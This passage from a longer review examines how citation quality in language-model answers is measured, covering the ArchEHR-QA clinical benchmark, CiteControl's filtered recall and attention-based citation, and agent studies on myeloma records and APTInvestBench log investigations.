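The response has a worse problem that neither score measures. None of the eight sentences establishes its main claim, that medication would not have been enough to clear the sludge. The only drugs mentioned in the excerpt are antibiotics, and no sentence compares ERCP with medication. This is a response failure because no choice of citations could support the claim.

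BioNLP's task page, *ArchEHR-QA 2025*, has another sample answer to nearly the same question. It cites exactly sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7, so its strict F1 would be 1.0. But it cites sentence 7 for the claim that medication alone could not have removed the stones, and that sentence doesn't mention medication. An "essential" sentence is therefore one that matters for answering the question, and the essential sentences together may not entail everything the answer claims.

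The benchmark combines results across cases in two ways. The macro score is the average of the individual case scores. The micro score adds up the correct, wrong and missed citations from all cases and then computes precision, recall and F1 once, so cases with many essential sentences count for more. Suppose a system cites both essential sentences in one case and two of ten in another, with no wrong citations. Its F1 is 1.0 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, for a macro F1 of 0.67. It found four of the 12 essential sentences overall, so its micro recall is 0.33 and its micro F1 is 0.50. The official citation score is strict micro F1.

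### Baselines: precise but incomplete

Soni and Demner-Fushman tested three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 cases, using three methods. In the "together" method, the model writes the answer and its citations at the same time. In "answer first", it writes the answer and adds citations in a separate step. In "evidence first", a program picks the sentences closest in meaning to the questions, and the model answers from those alone. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in the preprint of the dataset paper, give the strict micro scores in full. Each cell has precision, then recall, then F1:

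| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 65.3 / 32.8 / 43.7 | 62.4 / 41.8 / 50.0 | 58.2 / 33.3 / 42.4 |
| Answer first | 59.5 / 39.8 / 47.7 | 56.9 / 47.6 / 51.8 | 49.7 / 45.9 / 47.7 |
| Evidence first | 67.3 / 29.0 / 40.6 | 59.2 / 32.8 / 42.2 | 61.5 / 32.1 / 42.2 |

Precision is higher than recall in every cell. The models mostly cited sentences that mattered but left out more than half of the essential ones. Answering first gave the best F1 for all three models because it raised recall by 6 to 13 points and lowered precision by less. Perhaps a model finds more evidence when it rereads the note with a finished answer to support.

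Macro recall was also higher than micro recall for every model and method. Micro recall gives more weight to cases with many essential sentences, so the models must have found a smaller share of the evidence in those cases.

The poor results for evidence first reflect this version of the method more than the order of its steps. A simple similarity filter picked the sentences, and Soni and Demner-Fushman conclude that restricting the evidence created a bottleneck. However, the filter can't explain the whole loss. A baseline with no language model, which copied the filter's top sentences up to the word limit, had a recall of 38.0 and an F1 of 46.2. The models must therefore have received essential sentences from the filter and left them uncited.

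### The 2025 shared task

ArchEHR-QA became a public competition at the BioNLP workshop in 2025. Twenty-nine teams took part, and 24 of them described their systems. Twenty of those 24 selected evidence, often with a language model, before writing the answer. The overall score was the average of strict micro F1 and a "relevance" score, which measures how closely the answer's text resembles a reference text.

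Soni and colleagues published two sets of results, one using preliminary labels and the other using labels on which reviewers had reconciled their disagreements. With the preliminary labels, DMIS Lab had the highest overall score, at 53.7%, and ArgHiTZ had the highest strict F1, at 60.5%. With the reconciled labels, LAMAR had the highest of both, with 46.9% overall and a strict F1 of 58.8%.

The overall rankings changed too much for the citation labels to be the only cause. DMIS Lab fell from first place to 19th, mostly because the reference text also changed, from the note excerpts and questions in the preliminary results to the clinician's answer in the final results. Its relevance score dropped from 48.8% (the highest) to 15.4% (the lowest), while its strict F1 fell only from 58.6% to 52.8%. Isolating the effect of the labels requires looking at the citation scores alone.

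### Reviewers disagreed about what is essential

The clinicians reviewed the labels and agreed with 77.1% of them. Two-thirds of their 797 changes downgraded essential sentences, 318 to supplementary and 212 to not relevant. Demner-Fushman then reviewed the clinicians' labels and agreed with 84.7%. The most common change was again from essential to supplementary (323 of 576 changes). The counts in Soni and Demner-Fushman give slightly lower agreement rates, 76.9% and 83.3%.

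Over the two reviews, 641 sentences moved from essential to supplementary. The finished 134 cases have only about 700 supplementary sentences, so someone probably considered most of them essential. The reviewers saw the existing label before they decided, like the TREC assessors who edited GPT-4o's labels, and would probably have agreed less often if they had labeled the sentences without seeing it.

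These changes had a large effect on the competition. For all 24 teams and the organisers' baseline, strict precision fell and strict recall rose. The table shows some of them, with preliminary scores before the arrow and reconciled scores after it:

| System (2025) | Sentences cited per case | Strict precision | Strict recall | Strict F1 | Rank by strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgHiTZ | 13 | 55.8 → 38.0 | 65.9 → 73.6 | 60.5 → 50.1 | 1 → 12 |
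| DMIS Lab | 11 | 57.9 → 42.1 | 59.3 → 70.7 | 58.6 → 52.8 | 4 → 8 |
| LAMAR | 10 | 60.6 → 49.6 | 53.6 → 72.0 | 56.9 → 58.8 | 6 → 1 |
| FK | 6 | 66.7 → 59.1 | 38.2 → 55.6 | 48.6 → 57.3 | 12 → 3 |
| Baseline (Llama 3.3 70B) | 3 | 71.6 → 65.3 | 21.9 → 32.8 | 33.6 → 43.7 | – |

The overview doesn't report how many sentences each system cited, but the scores imply it. Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of correct citations, so dividing one by the other gives:

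precision / recall = essential sentences / cited sentences

The final test set has 6.6 essential sentences per case, which gives the numbers in the second column. The answers did not change between the two rounds of scoring, so any change in the ratio must come from the number of essential sentences. The ratio fell by about 39% for every system in the table, so by the same formula the preliminary labels had nearly 11 essential sentences per case. The same calculation on the lenient scores shows that the total number of essential and supplementary sentences rose slightly. On balance, reconciliation relabeled about four essential sentences per case as supplementary.

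That explains the new ranking. ArgHiTZ cited about 13 sentences per case, which was close to the 11 marked essential in the preliminary labels but about twice the 6.6 in the reconciled labels. FK cited six, and its score rose nine points even though its submission hadn't changed. ArgHiTZ had the best citation score under the preliminary labels and ranked in the middle under the reconciled ones.

The 20 development cases average only 1.3 supplementary sentences each, compared with 5.5 in the test cases, so teams had little chance to learn which sentences count as supplementary.

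The rules set no limit on citations, and 13 sentences is half the average excerpt. A system that cited every sentence in every test excerpt would have had a strict micro F1 of about 40% under the reconciled labels, higher than five of the 24 teams. Under the preliminary labels it would have had about 59%, within two points of the best score. Its lenient F1 would have been about 64%, enough for sixth place. Citing a whole excerpt helps a patient little, so an F1 score is hard to interpret here without the precision and recall.

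### Pooled citations hide which claim each one supports

All of these scores treat an answer as a single list of citations. They don't record which sentence of the answer cites which sentence of the note, so shuffling the citations among the answer's sentences wouldn't change the score.

Even a clinician's answer can contain a wrong citation that doesn't lower its score. In one case, an 88-year-old woman received antibiotics in hospital after a head injury. Sentence 5 of the note reports that her oxygen levels were low and that a chest X-ray indicated pneumonia. Sentence 6 reports that doctors started antibiotics and she improved. The clinician's answer cites sentence 6 for the X-ray finding, so a reader who follows that citation finds the treatment but not the diagnosis. The answer still gets a perfect score because, as a whole, it cites sentences 5 and 6, which are the only essential ones.

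Pooling can also give credit for evidence that an answer misreports. One system answered the same question by claiming that doctors gave the antibiotics as a precaution after the head injury, and cited sentences 2, 3, 6 and 7. The note contradicts this claim, but sentence 6 still counts as a correct citation, so the answer gets a strict F1 of 0.33. Soni and Demner-Fushman read some of Llama 4's answers and also found that they sometimes cited a relevant sentence but got its content wrong.

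ArchEHR-QA penalises a claim without a citation only if the omission leaves an essential note sentence uncited anywhere in the answer. The 2025 task page allows the scorer to ignore unsupported sentences, and the score counts only sentences of the note, so the claim itself cannot count as a failure. ALCE, by contrast, would give the claim a recall of 0.

### The 2026 tasks: finding evidence and matching it to claims

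The 2026 edition, at the CL4Health workshop, splits the problem into four parts. In CL4Health's call for *ArchEHR-QA 2026*, the organisers list them as follows:

1. Rewrite the patient's question as a clinician would, in at most 15 words.
2. Select the minimal set of note sentences that supports answering the question (evidence identification).
3. Write an answer of up to 75 words.
4. For each sentence of an answer, find the note sentences that support it (evidence alignment).

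The evidence identification task still uses the essential and supplementary labels, but the system no longer has to write an answer. The alignment task scores each link between an answer sentence and a note sentence. For example, the clinician's answer about ERCP has five sentences, which cite note sentences 1, 1, 5, 6 and 7 in that order. If a system gave the same citations but swapped 5 and 6, its pooled score would still be 1.0. Only three of its five links would be correct, so its alignment F1 would be 0.6.

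Separating the two tasks makes errors easier to diagnose, but no 2026 task measures whether a system's citations support its own claims, which the 2025 task attempted, though crudely. Systems now align the clinician's answer with evidence, rather than their own answer, and the answers they write are scored only on their text.

The "minimal set" is also not always unique. If a note states a diagnosis twice, labels on individual sentences can't record that either sentence would do. What counts as minimal also depends on what the answer will say. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed around that second problem. The system writes several candidate answers with citations, then labels a note sentence essential only if removing it would leave those answers unsupported. This is the same test that defines a minimal evidence set, except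 that a language model applies it to its own drafts.

Strict micro scores for evidence identification, on 47 new cases, were close together:

| Team (2026) | Models | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | GPT-4.1 | 60.2 | 67.6 | 63.7 |
| UIC-AIHealth4All | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 59.3 | 67.0 | 62.9 |
| Yale-DM-Lab | o3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 | 52.3 | 75.7 | 61.9 |
| HealthNLP_Retrievers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4 | 62.1 | 60.2 |

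The winning system (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026, *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*) searched automatically for the best prompt and then took a majority vote over five runs. It used an older model than two lower-ranked teams did. With so few cases, a gap of one or two points is weak evidence that one method is better than another. The 2026 scores also can't be compared directly with the best strict F1 of 58.8% in 2025, because systems that year had to cite evidence in an answer and faced different cases.

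Disagreement over the labels may explain some of the gap between these scores and 100%, but not all of it. Demner-Fushman's review changed 323 sentences from essential to supplementary, leaving about 880 essential sentences in the 134 cases. The clinicians' original labels would therefore have a strict F1 of at most 85% if scored against the final labels. The best systems score about 20 points lower.

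In *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Irankhah and Fodeh (2026) ran several models on the 20 development cases. When they kept only sentences that a majority of models chose, precision was 72.9%, recall 42.2% and F1 53.4%. When they kept every sentence that any model chose, precision fell to 64.7%, but recall rose to 63.6% and F1 to 64.2%. The models evidently found different essential sentences, many of which the majority vote excluded. Irankhah and Fodeh infer that missing evidence does more harm than extra evidence. That may be true for patients, but F1 can't establish it, because it weights precision and recall equally. F1 rose in this experiment because recall had more room to improve.

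### A quiet change to lenient recall

The lenient score seems to have changed in 2026. Majeedi and colleagues list strict and lenient results for six teams, and each team's recall is the same on both. Neural's recall, for example, is 67.6% on both, while its precision rises from 60.2% under strict scoring to 77.8% under lenient scoring. Under the 2025 rule, the two recalls would match only if a team found exactly the same share of the supplementary sentences as of the essential ones, which is very unlikely to happen by chance for all six teams.

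The numbers instead fit a rule under which recall counts only essential sentences, so omitting a supplementary one no longer lowers a system's score. Neither the team papers nor the dataset's PhysioNet page mentions this rule. Arvan and colleagues still describe the lenient score as a comparison with essential and supplementary sentences together, although their lenient and strict recall are both 66.96%. The PhysioNet page still has the old definition, which penalises omitting supplementary sentences.

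The new rule matches the labels better. If supplementary sentences are optional, an answer shouldn't lose points for leaving them out. The clinician's citations in the ERCP case would now get a lenient F1 of 1.0 instead of 0.8, and citing only the two supplementary sentences would get 0 instead of 0.5. But lenient scores from 2025 and 2026 are not comparable, because a rise between the two years would partly reflect the change of rule.

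Lenient precision still helps to explain errors. In *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Hosen, Hussein and colleagues (2026) report precision of 58.4% under the strict score and 75.7% under the lenient one. About two-fifths of the system's apparent errors were therefore supplementary sentences, which an answer may cite. Hosen and colleagues also describe their rate of missed evidence as low, which is too generous, because recall was 62.1% and the system therefore missed nearly four in ten essential sentences.

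### Matching sentences to claims is easier

Systems scored much higher on alignment than on evidence identification. The top team, BIT.UA-AAUBS, had a micro F1 of 81.5% on 147 cases, with 88.0% precision and 75.9% recall. Alignment is probably easier because an answer sentence already contains the fact to look for, whereas in evidence identification a system has to guess which facts a clinician would consider essential.

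Most of the leading teams had higher precision than recall, and some chose that trade-off. Arvan and colleagues told their model to cite only the note sentence that directly states the fact. Majeedi and colleagues had theirs remove links that were "indirect or inferential". Such instructions prevent unnecessary citations, but they can also exclude needed evidence when a claim depends on several sentences. Hosen and colleagues report that their own system sometimes skipped sentences that gave implicit support or formed part of a longer chain of evidence.

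In an example on the dataset page, a clinician writes that doctors recommended cardiac catheterisation for worsening heart failure, which an echocardiogram had confirmed, and cites sentences 5, 10 and 18 of the note. If a system links only sentence 5, alignment scoring gives it credit for one of the three links but doesn't test whether that sentence is sufficient for the claim.

### Comparison with human ratings

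Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*, tested how well the automatic scores match human opinion. Their sample was 2,800 answers to the 100 test cases of 2025, from the 24 described systems and four baselines. Three medical students rated each answer on whether it answered the question, used the evidence in the note, and used general medical knowledge appropriately. Soni and Demner-Fushman then compared the students' ranking of the 28 systems with the ranking under each automatic score.

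For use of evidence, citation scores matched the human ranking only moderately well:

| Automatic score | Kendall's tau with human ranking for use of evidence |
|---|---|
| Citation precision | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Citation recall | 0.32 to 0.39 |
| Citation F1 | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Word overlap with the essential sentences and question (SARI) | 0.55 to 0.66 |

A tau of 0.36 means the two rankings put about 68% of pairs of systems in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For precision, the share is only 56% to 58%.

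SARI did better even though it doesn't use the citations and instead compares an answer's wording with a reference text. But it correlated negatively (about −0.4) with the students' ratings of whether the answer addressed the question. They gave the lowest of these ratings mainly to answers that rephrased the note without addressing what the patient had asked. Copying the source therefore raises an answer's SARI score, as it does ALCE's citation score.

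Soni and Demner-Fushman suggest that citation F1 mostly reflects how well a system selects evidence, because nearly all of the systems selected their evidence before writing the answer. They warn against treating a high citation F1 as proof that the answer uses that evidence.

The rating scale is another likely reason for the weak match. Under the full instructions in the study's preprint (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025), an answer counts as using the evidence if *at least one* of its assertions follows from the note, and as refuting it if at least one contradicts the note. The students did not have to check every claim or whether its citations were the right ones. An answer with one supported claim and six useless citations could pass, which may explain why citation precision mattered so little. The students chose "yes" in 82.6% of their judgements, and their agreement beyond chance was low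 (a multi-rater kappa of 0.22).

The ratings therefore can't show whether ArchEHR-QA's citation scores measure sufficient evidence, because the students weren't rating that either. One answer about the antibiotics got the best ratings on all three questions, and its strict F1 is perfect because it cites sentences 5 and 6. But it cites sentence 5 for the claim that the pneumonia could have led to further complications if left untreated, and that sentence reports only the low oxygen, the X-ray and the diagnosis. The claim is medically sensible, and the raters could accept it as general knowledge, but a patient who followed the citation would not find it in the record.

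## A correct answer with incomplete citations: CiteControl

A low citation score on ALCE or ArchEHR-QA can come from an answer that the sources don't support or from a supported answer with incomplete citations. Buchmann and Gurevych built a benchmark called CiteControl to tell these cases apart. They call the first a *response failure*. For example, if a model dates the coup attempt in the capital of the DR Congo to 1960, no choice of citations can support that answer. In a *citation failure*, the model might give the correct date, 28 March 2004, but cite documents 3 and 4 when documents 2 and 4 are needed to support it.

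The two failures need different fixes, and scoring them together also makes models hard to compare, because a model that answers more questions correctly can get a higher citation score without citing any better.

Most earlier benchmarks can't separate citation failure from a wrong answer. They often have no reliable way to check whether a long answer is correct, and they rely on an entailment model or an LLM judge to decide whether the citations are sufficient. These models make the most mistakes on claims that need several documents, where citation failure is also most likely.

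CiteControl avoids both problems by using questions with short, known answers and complete gold labels for the evidence. Each question comes with about 20 documents that always include all of the gold evidence, so a missing citation can't be the result of a failed search. The other documents are distractors that aren't needed to answer the question. A program can then score each response by comparing its answer and cited document numbers with the correct ones.

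### Filtered recall

Recall here means the share of the gold documents that the model cites. If *E\** is the set of gold documents for a question and *C* is the set of the first *k* documents that the model cites, then:

recall at *k* = |*E\** ∩ *C*| / |*E\**|, where *k* = |*E\**| + 1

A model can therefore cite one surplus document without losing marks, but it can't get full marks by citing all 20. *Filtered* recall is the average recall over only the questions the model answered correctly. A yes-or-no or multiple-choice answer is correct if it matches the known answer exactly. Other answers are correct if their F1 score, based on the words shared with the known answer, exceeds 0.7.

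Here is the calculation for four invented questions:

| Question | Gold documents | *k* | Answer | Documents cited, in order | Recall at *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 | 3 | right | 4 | 0.5 |
| B | 1, 6, 9 | 4 | right | 9, 6, 1 | 1 |
| C | 7, 11 | 3 | right | 11, 5, 12, 7 | 0.5 |
| D | 3, 8 | 3 | wrong | 5 | 0 |

On question C, document 7 comes fourth, so it doesn't count. Average recall over all four questions is 2/4 = 0.50. Filtered recall, which leaves out question D, is 2/3 = 0.67. One in three correct answers has complete evidence, a share that neither recall figure measures.

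The filter makes some mistakes. On RepliQA, one of the four datasets, GPT-5.2 cited the right document for 99.5% of questions but passed the answer test on only 82.8%, probably in part because some good answers were worded differently from the expected ones. The filter also accepts lucky guesses. On NeoQA, another of the datasets, GPT-5.2 chose the right option on 46.7% of the multiple-choice questions without seeing any documents. If a model guesses correctly and cites the wrong article, CiteControl counts a citation failure, even though the model may never have found the evidence.

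### One document, a chain or a combination

Buchmann and Gurevych wanted to know how the relation between an answer and its evidence affects citation, so they chose datasets that differ in two ways. One is the reasoning that a reader needs to get from the evidence to the answer:

- Single: one document is enough.
- Multi-hop: the reader follows a chain of facts, and the last fact is the answer. The coup question works like this.
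- Intersection: the reader combines facts into a new one, for example by working out the time between two events.

The other is whether a gold document contains the answer word for word (*explicit*) or only helps to establish it (*implicit*). In the coup question, document 4 is explicit because it gives the date, while document 2 is implicit because it only identifies the capital.

| Dataset | Test questions | Gold documents per question | Reasoning | Is the answer in the evidence word for word? |
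|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | 2,087 | 1.0 | Single | Yes |
| BoolQ-M | 2,173 | 1.0 | Single | No (answers are "yes" or "no") |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | 2.4 | Multi-hop, 2 to 4 links | Only in the last link |
| NeoQA | 1,157 | 1.9 | Multi-hop or intersection | Only in the last link of a chain |

BoolQ-M is a modified version of an older dataset of yes-or-no questions. A language model replaced the real names with invented ones, which makes the questions harder to answer from memory. NeoQA uses fictional news articles for the same reason. MuSiQue is based on real Wikipedia paragraphs, and models can answer some of its questions without reading those paragraphs.

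The distractors also differ between datasets. In BoolQ-M, they are random paragraphs from other questions, so the one gold document may be easy to spot by its topic. In RepliQA, most come from the same document as the evidence where possible, and in NeoQA they come from the same fictional series of events.

### Results for 18 models

In the 2026 version of their paper, Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models from five families. Each model saw three worked examples and then answered with document numbers in square brackets. The table shows six of them. "All" is recall over every question, and the other recall figures are filtered:

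| Model (tested by 2026) | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue, all | MuSiQue, filtered | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 44.7 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 41.1 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 62.5 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.6 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 80.5 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 80.2 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

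With a single gold document, every model of about 3 billion parameters or more scored above 95. Every model scored lower when a question required several documents. Size alone didn't prevent the drop, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama did slightly worse on MuSiQue than the 8-billion-parameter one.

The two MuSiQue columns show why the filter matters. For Qwen3 32B, they differ by nearly 14 points, and an unfiltered score would mix its citation failures with the 46% of questions it got wrong. GPT-5.2 answered 68.6% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, and its two recall figures imply that it still cited about 65% of the gold documents on the rest. Those citations count toward the unfiltered score even though they can't support a wrong answer.

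Average recall makes the results look better than they are for a reader who wants to verify an answer. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.2 had a filtered recall of 87.0, but 504 of its roughly 1,658 correct answers (about 30%) did not cite every gold document. By the same calculation, the share was 46% for GPT-5 mini, 52% for Qwen3 32B and 88% for Llama 3.3 70B. On NeoQA, it was 12% for GPT-5.2.

These percentages depend on the strict view that a model should cite even links that many readers know. But not all of MuSiQue's links are common knowledge, and a model has no information about which ones a particular reader knows.

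### Losing the earlier links

Models were best at citing the last document in a chain, which contains the answer, and their recall fell sharply for the earlier documents. Word overlap is a plausible explanation. In MuSiQue, the last document contains on average 97% of the words in the answer, while the earlier gold documents contain 7% to 12% and the distractors contain 10%. A model that has written "28 March 2004" and then looks for a matching document will find document 4, but those words don't identify document 2. To cite document 2, the model has to retrace the reasoning that led to the date.

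Two search methods help to test this explanation. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query, and Dragon is a small neural model that ranks them by similarity of meaning. Buchmann and Gurevych gave both methods the question and the correct answer. Unlike the language models, both did better on the first link of a four-link chain than on the second, probably because the question contains clues to where the chain begins. Dragon had a recall of 70.4 on MuSiQue, higher than 13 of the 18 language models, though it had the advantages of receiving the correct answer and always returning the full *k* documents allowed.

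An implicit relation between a document and the answer isn't enough to cause citation failure. In BoolQ-M, no document contains the answer in any useful sense, yet most models cited the right one almost every time. Failures seem to start when one document contains the answer and another doesn't. In NeoQA's time-span questions, a reader has to calculate the answer, such as "28 days", from dates in two articles. In its chained questions, one of the two articles contains the answer. Most models had higher recall on the time-span questions. Buchmann and Gurevych infer that an explicit match biases models towards citing only the document that contains it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty.

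The errors on MuSiQue fit the same explanation. When GPT-5.2 gave a correct answer with incomplete evidence, it cited on average one document too few, and 88.8% of the documents it cited were correct. Most of the other models also cited at least one document too few. The models almost never gave an answer with no citations, so a check for uncited answers would have missed nearly all of these failures.

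Asking models to cite more might not help much. In its failed cases on MuSiQue, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, came closest to the right number of documents, falling short by only 0.5, but just 73.2% of its citations were correct. Models that came closer to the right number tended to be less precise. For most models, later citations were also less likely to be correct than earlier ones, as if the models listed their most confident choices first, though the GPT models stayed precise to the end of the list. Wrong citations were a bigger part of the problem on NeoQA, where precision in failed cases was 82.5% for GPT-5.2 and 66.4% for Qwen3 32B.

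Buchmann and Gurevych also suspected that models would cite worse when they already knew the answer, because they would pay less attention to the documents. On MuSiQue, however, models cited better on questions they could answer without the documents. On RepliQA and BoolQ-M, some models cited better on these questions and others cited worse.

### Adding attention and search scores

If a model used document 2 to work out the answer but didn't cite it, its internal activity might still show that the document mattered. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model, as it processes each word, puts weight on other words in its context. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of weights. For an answer *r* and a document *s*, Buchmann and Gurevych calculate a score for head *h*:

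score*ₕ*(*r*, *s*) = (1/|*r*|) Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *aₕ*(*rᵢ*, *sⱼ*)

Here |*r*| is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, and *aₕ*(*rᵢ*, *sⱼ*) is the attention from token *i* of the answer to token *j* of the document. The score is the total attention from an answer token to the document, averaged over all the answer's tokens.

They compared three ways of combining the attention heads. The simplest, ICR, averages them all. QR uses only the 16 or 32 heads that gave the highest scores to relevant documents in training examples. AT2 learns a weight for each head by removing documents at random and measuring how much this changes the probability of the original answer. QR and AT2 nearly always did better than ICR. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, attention worked better when the reasoning text was hidden during the calculation.

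The full method, Citention, scores each document by a weighted sum of the attention scores, the search scores from BM25 and Dragon, and the model's own confidence in each citation it generated. It learns the weights from examples and cites the documents with the highest totals. The parts complement each other, as the results for the two larger Qwen models on MuSiQue show. Attention gave the biggest improvement on the document containing the answer, while Dragon did best on the documents needed for earlier reasoning steps.

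The table compares the model's own citations with the combined method. All figures are filtered recall:

| Model | MuSiQue, own citations | MuSiQue, Dragon alone | MuSiQue, combined | Four-dataset average, own → combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.1 | 71.3 | 76.8 | 27.2 → 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 | 71.8 | 80.9 | 78.7 → 91.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.1 | 71.9 | 79.1 | 76.9 → 90.9 |
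| Qwen3 1.7B | 40.9 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 71.1 → 87.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.0 | 74.5 | 83.9 | 86.8 → 92.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.1 | 73.8 | 85.4 | 89.3 → 93.8 |

These are large gains for little extra computing, but the comparison favours the combined method. It always cites *k* documents, where *k* is the number of gold documents plus one. A real system doesn't know how many documents a question needs. The model didn't have this information when it produced its own citations, and its main fault on MuSiQue was citing too few documents. Some of the gain must come from always citing *k* documents, and filtered recall doesn't penalise the surplus document that this adds. Dragon alone, which doesn't use the language model's attention, accounts for most of the gain for the two smallest models.

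A second test used two datasets without complete gold labels, one of questions about scientific papers and one of summaries of US government reports. Each method cited its two highest-scoring passages, and an entailment model judged whether they supported the statement. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of supported statements rose from 44.9% with the model's own citations to 80.3% with the combined method. For Qwen3 32B, it rose only from 55.9% to 60.5%. Attention alone did about as well as the combined method in this test, perhaps because it can use more words when the answer is longer.

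Computing the attention scores requires access to a model's internals, which users of closed models such as GPT-5.2 don't have. As a result, nobody has shown that the method would help the model with the best citations.

### Finding out whether the missing evidence was available

In CiteControl, the model always has the evidence in its prompt. A working system has to find it first, so an incomplete citation could also result from a failed search. Three studies from 2026 tried to separate these causes.

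In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) tested an agent (a language model that chooses its own searches over several rounds) on the hospital records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Treatment can last for decades, and half of the 100 patients in the main test had more than 50 documents. The agent ran on GPT-OSS 120B and answered questions such as whether a patient had ever had dialysis, or which criteria for a certain therapy they met. Oncologists had answered the same questions independently.

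Two reviewers then split 96 of the agent's answers between them and rated whether the cited documents supported each one fully, partially or not at all. If support was incomplete, they looked for the cause in the patient's record:

- Retrieval failure: the record contained a relevant document, but the agent's searches didn't return it.
- Reasoning failure: the searches returned the document, but the agent didn't use it or misread it.
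- True knowledge gap: the record didn't contain the information.

The citations were insufficient for 22 answers. Of the 18 with no support at all, 15 (83%) were retrieval failures. In the other three (17%), the agent had retrieved a relevant document but didn't cite it, so better citing could have fixed at most those three.

All 22 of these answers differed from the experts' consensus. The 48 sampled answers that agreed with it all had full support, so the reviewers found no correct answers with incomplete citations. This is surprising, because in CiteControl the same model, GPT-OSS 120B, left out evidence in more than half of its correct answers on MuSiQue. The tasks differ, since a single document can settle many of the myeloma questions, and the agent followed detailed written instructions for each type of question. The reviewers may also have accepted citations that would be incomplete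 under a gold label, because a haematologist can fill in a missing step without noticing. And with only 48 answers, the review could easily have missed a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

The 22 in 96 overstates the agent's overall rate because Moll and colleagues deliberately drew half of the sample from answers that differed from the consensus, while only 115 of 469 did in the full run. Adjusting for this gives insufficient citations for roughly 11% of answers. Not all 115 were wrong, since a senior haematologist judged 39 of them acceptable or ambiguous and another 11 better than the reference answer.

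"Retrieval failure" can cover two problems. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) divides the documents an agent needs but never retrieves into *unreachable* ones, which no query it could have made would have returned, and *unasked* ones, which some untried query would have returned. Only the unreachable ones are failures of the search tool. If changing only the agent gets a document retrieved, the document was reachable, but a failed change doesn't show that it was unreachable, because a better query might still exist. The myeloma reviewers didn't make this distinction, so some of their retrieval failures may have happened because the agent stopped searching too early.

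### Retrieved but not cited

Security analysts who investigate a break-in piece together what the attacker did from millions of log records. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave this job to agents, using reconstructions of real "advanced persistent threats", which are long, stealthy intrusions. The agents searched the logs and wrote reports that cited individual records.

One record may give only the number of the process that created a file, while another shows which program that process was. A reader needs both to know which program created the file. With complete logs, 70.1% of the attacker's actions need at least two records, and 63.4% have more than one sufficient set of records. Any one complete set is enough, as in the FEVER score.

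Wang and colleagues apply this same rule at three stages: to all the logs available, to the records that the agent's searches returned, and to the records that its report cites. If *N* is the number of actions by the attacker, and *R*, *O* and *K* are the numbers with sufficient evidence at the three stages, then:

*K*/*N* = (*R*/*N*) × (*O*/*R*) × (*K*/*O*)

The first factor measures the logs, the second the search, and the third the citations. Readers can therefore trace a low score to the stage that caused it, which they could not do from a score for the final report alone.

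Averaged over 11 models, the searches returned sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the logs could establish, and the reports cited sufficient evidence for 25.0%. The table shows four of the models:

| Model (September 2026) | Sufficient evidence retrieved (*O*/*R*) | Sufficient evidence cited (*K*/*R*) | Share of retrieved support kept (*K*/*O*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 18.3% | 4.3% | 23.5% |
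| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 41.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 42.1% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 48.2% | 63.8% |

For MiniMax-M2, search was by far the bigger problem. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 11 at finding evidence, lost slightly more actions between search and report than in the search itself. As search improves, incomplete citation makes up more of the remaining problem.

Wang and colleagues also tested the agents with fewer logs. In one condition, they kept only the logs from individual computers and removed the separate network logs. They compared the new reports with those based on complete logs, counting only actions that the remaining logs could still establish. Of the actions that had sufficient citations with complete logs, 35.5% no longer had them. In 72.7% of these losses, the new searches hadn't returned a complete set of evidence. In the other 27.3%, the searches had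 returned a complete set, but the report didn't cite it. That second share was 55.6% when the agents instead had logs with older records missing, so the split depends heavily on the conditions. Some of the losses may also be due to chance, because each comparison involves two separate runs of an agent that doesn't behave the same way every time.

Some of these omissions aren't strictly citation failures, because the score doesn't check whether the report describes the action at all. An agent that retrieved both records about the file but never realised that they belonged to the attack would lose the point, even though its mistake was in the analysis. Records also count as retrieved when the agent saw only a shortened preview of them. In one run, however, Wang and colleagues confirmed that the search had returned the complete text of the evidence for five actions that still lacked sufficient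 citations.

The software around the model also affected the results. With the same model, MiniMax-M3, a simple framework called Ref-ReAct kept 88.6% of the support it retrieved, compared with 69.0% for OpenAI's Codex. But Ref-ReAct cited 15.0 records for every action it supported, about twice as many as Codex. Part of its advantage may therefore come from citing unnecessary records, which this score doesn't penalise.

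### People leave out premises too

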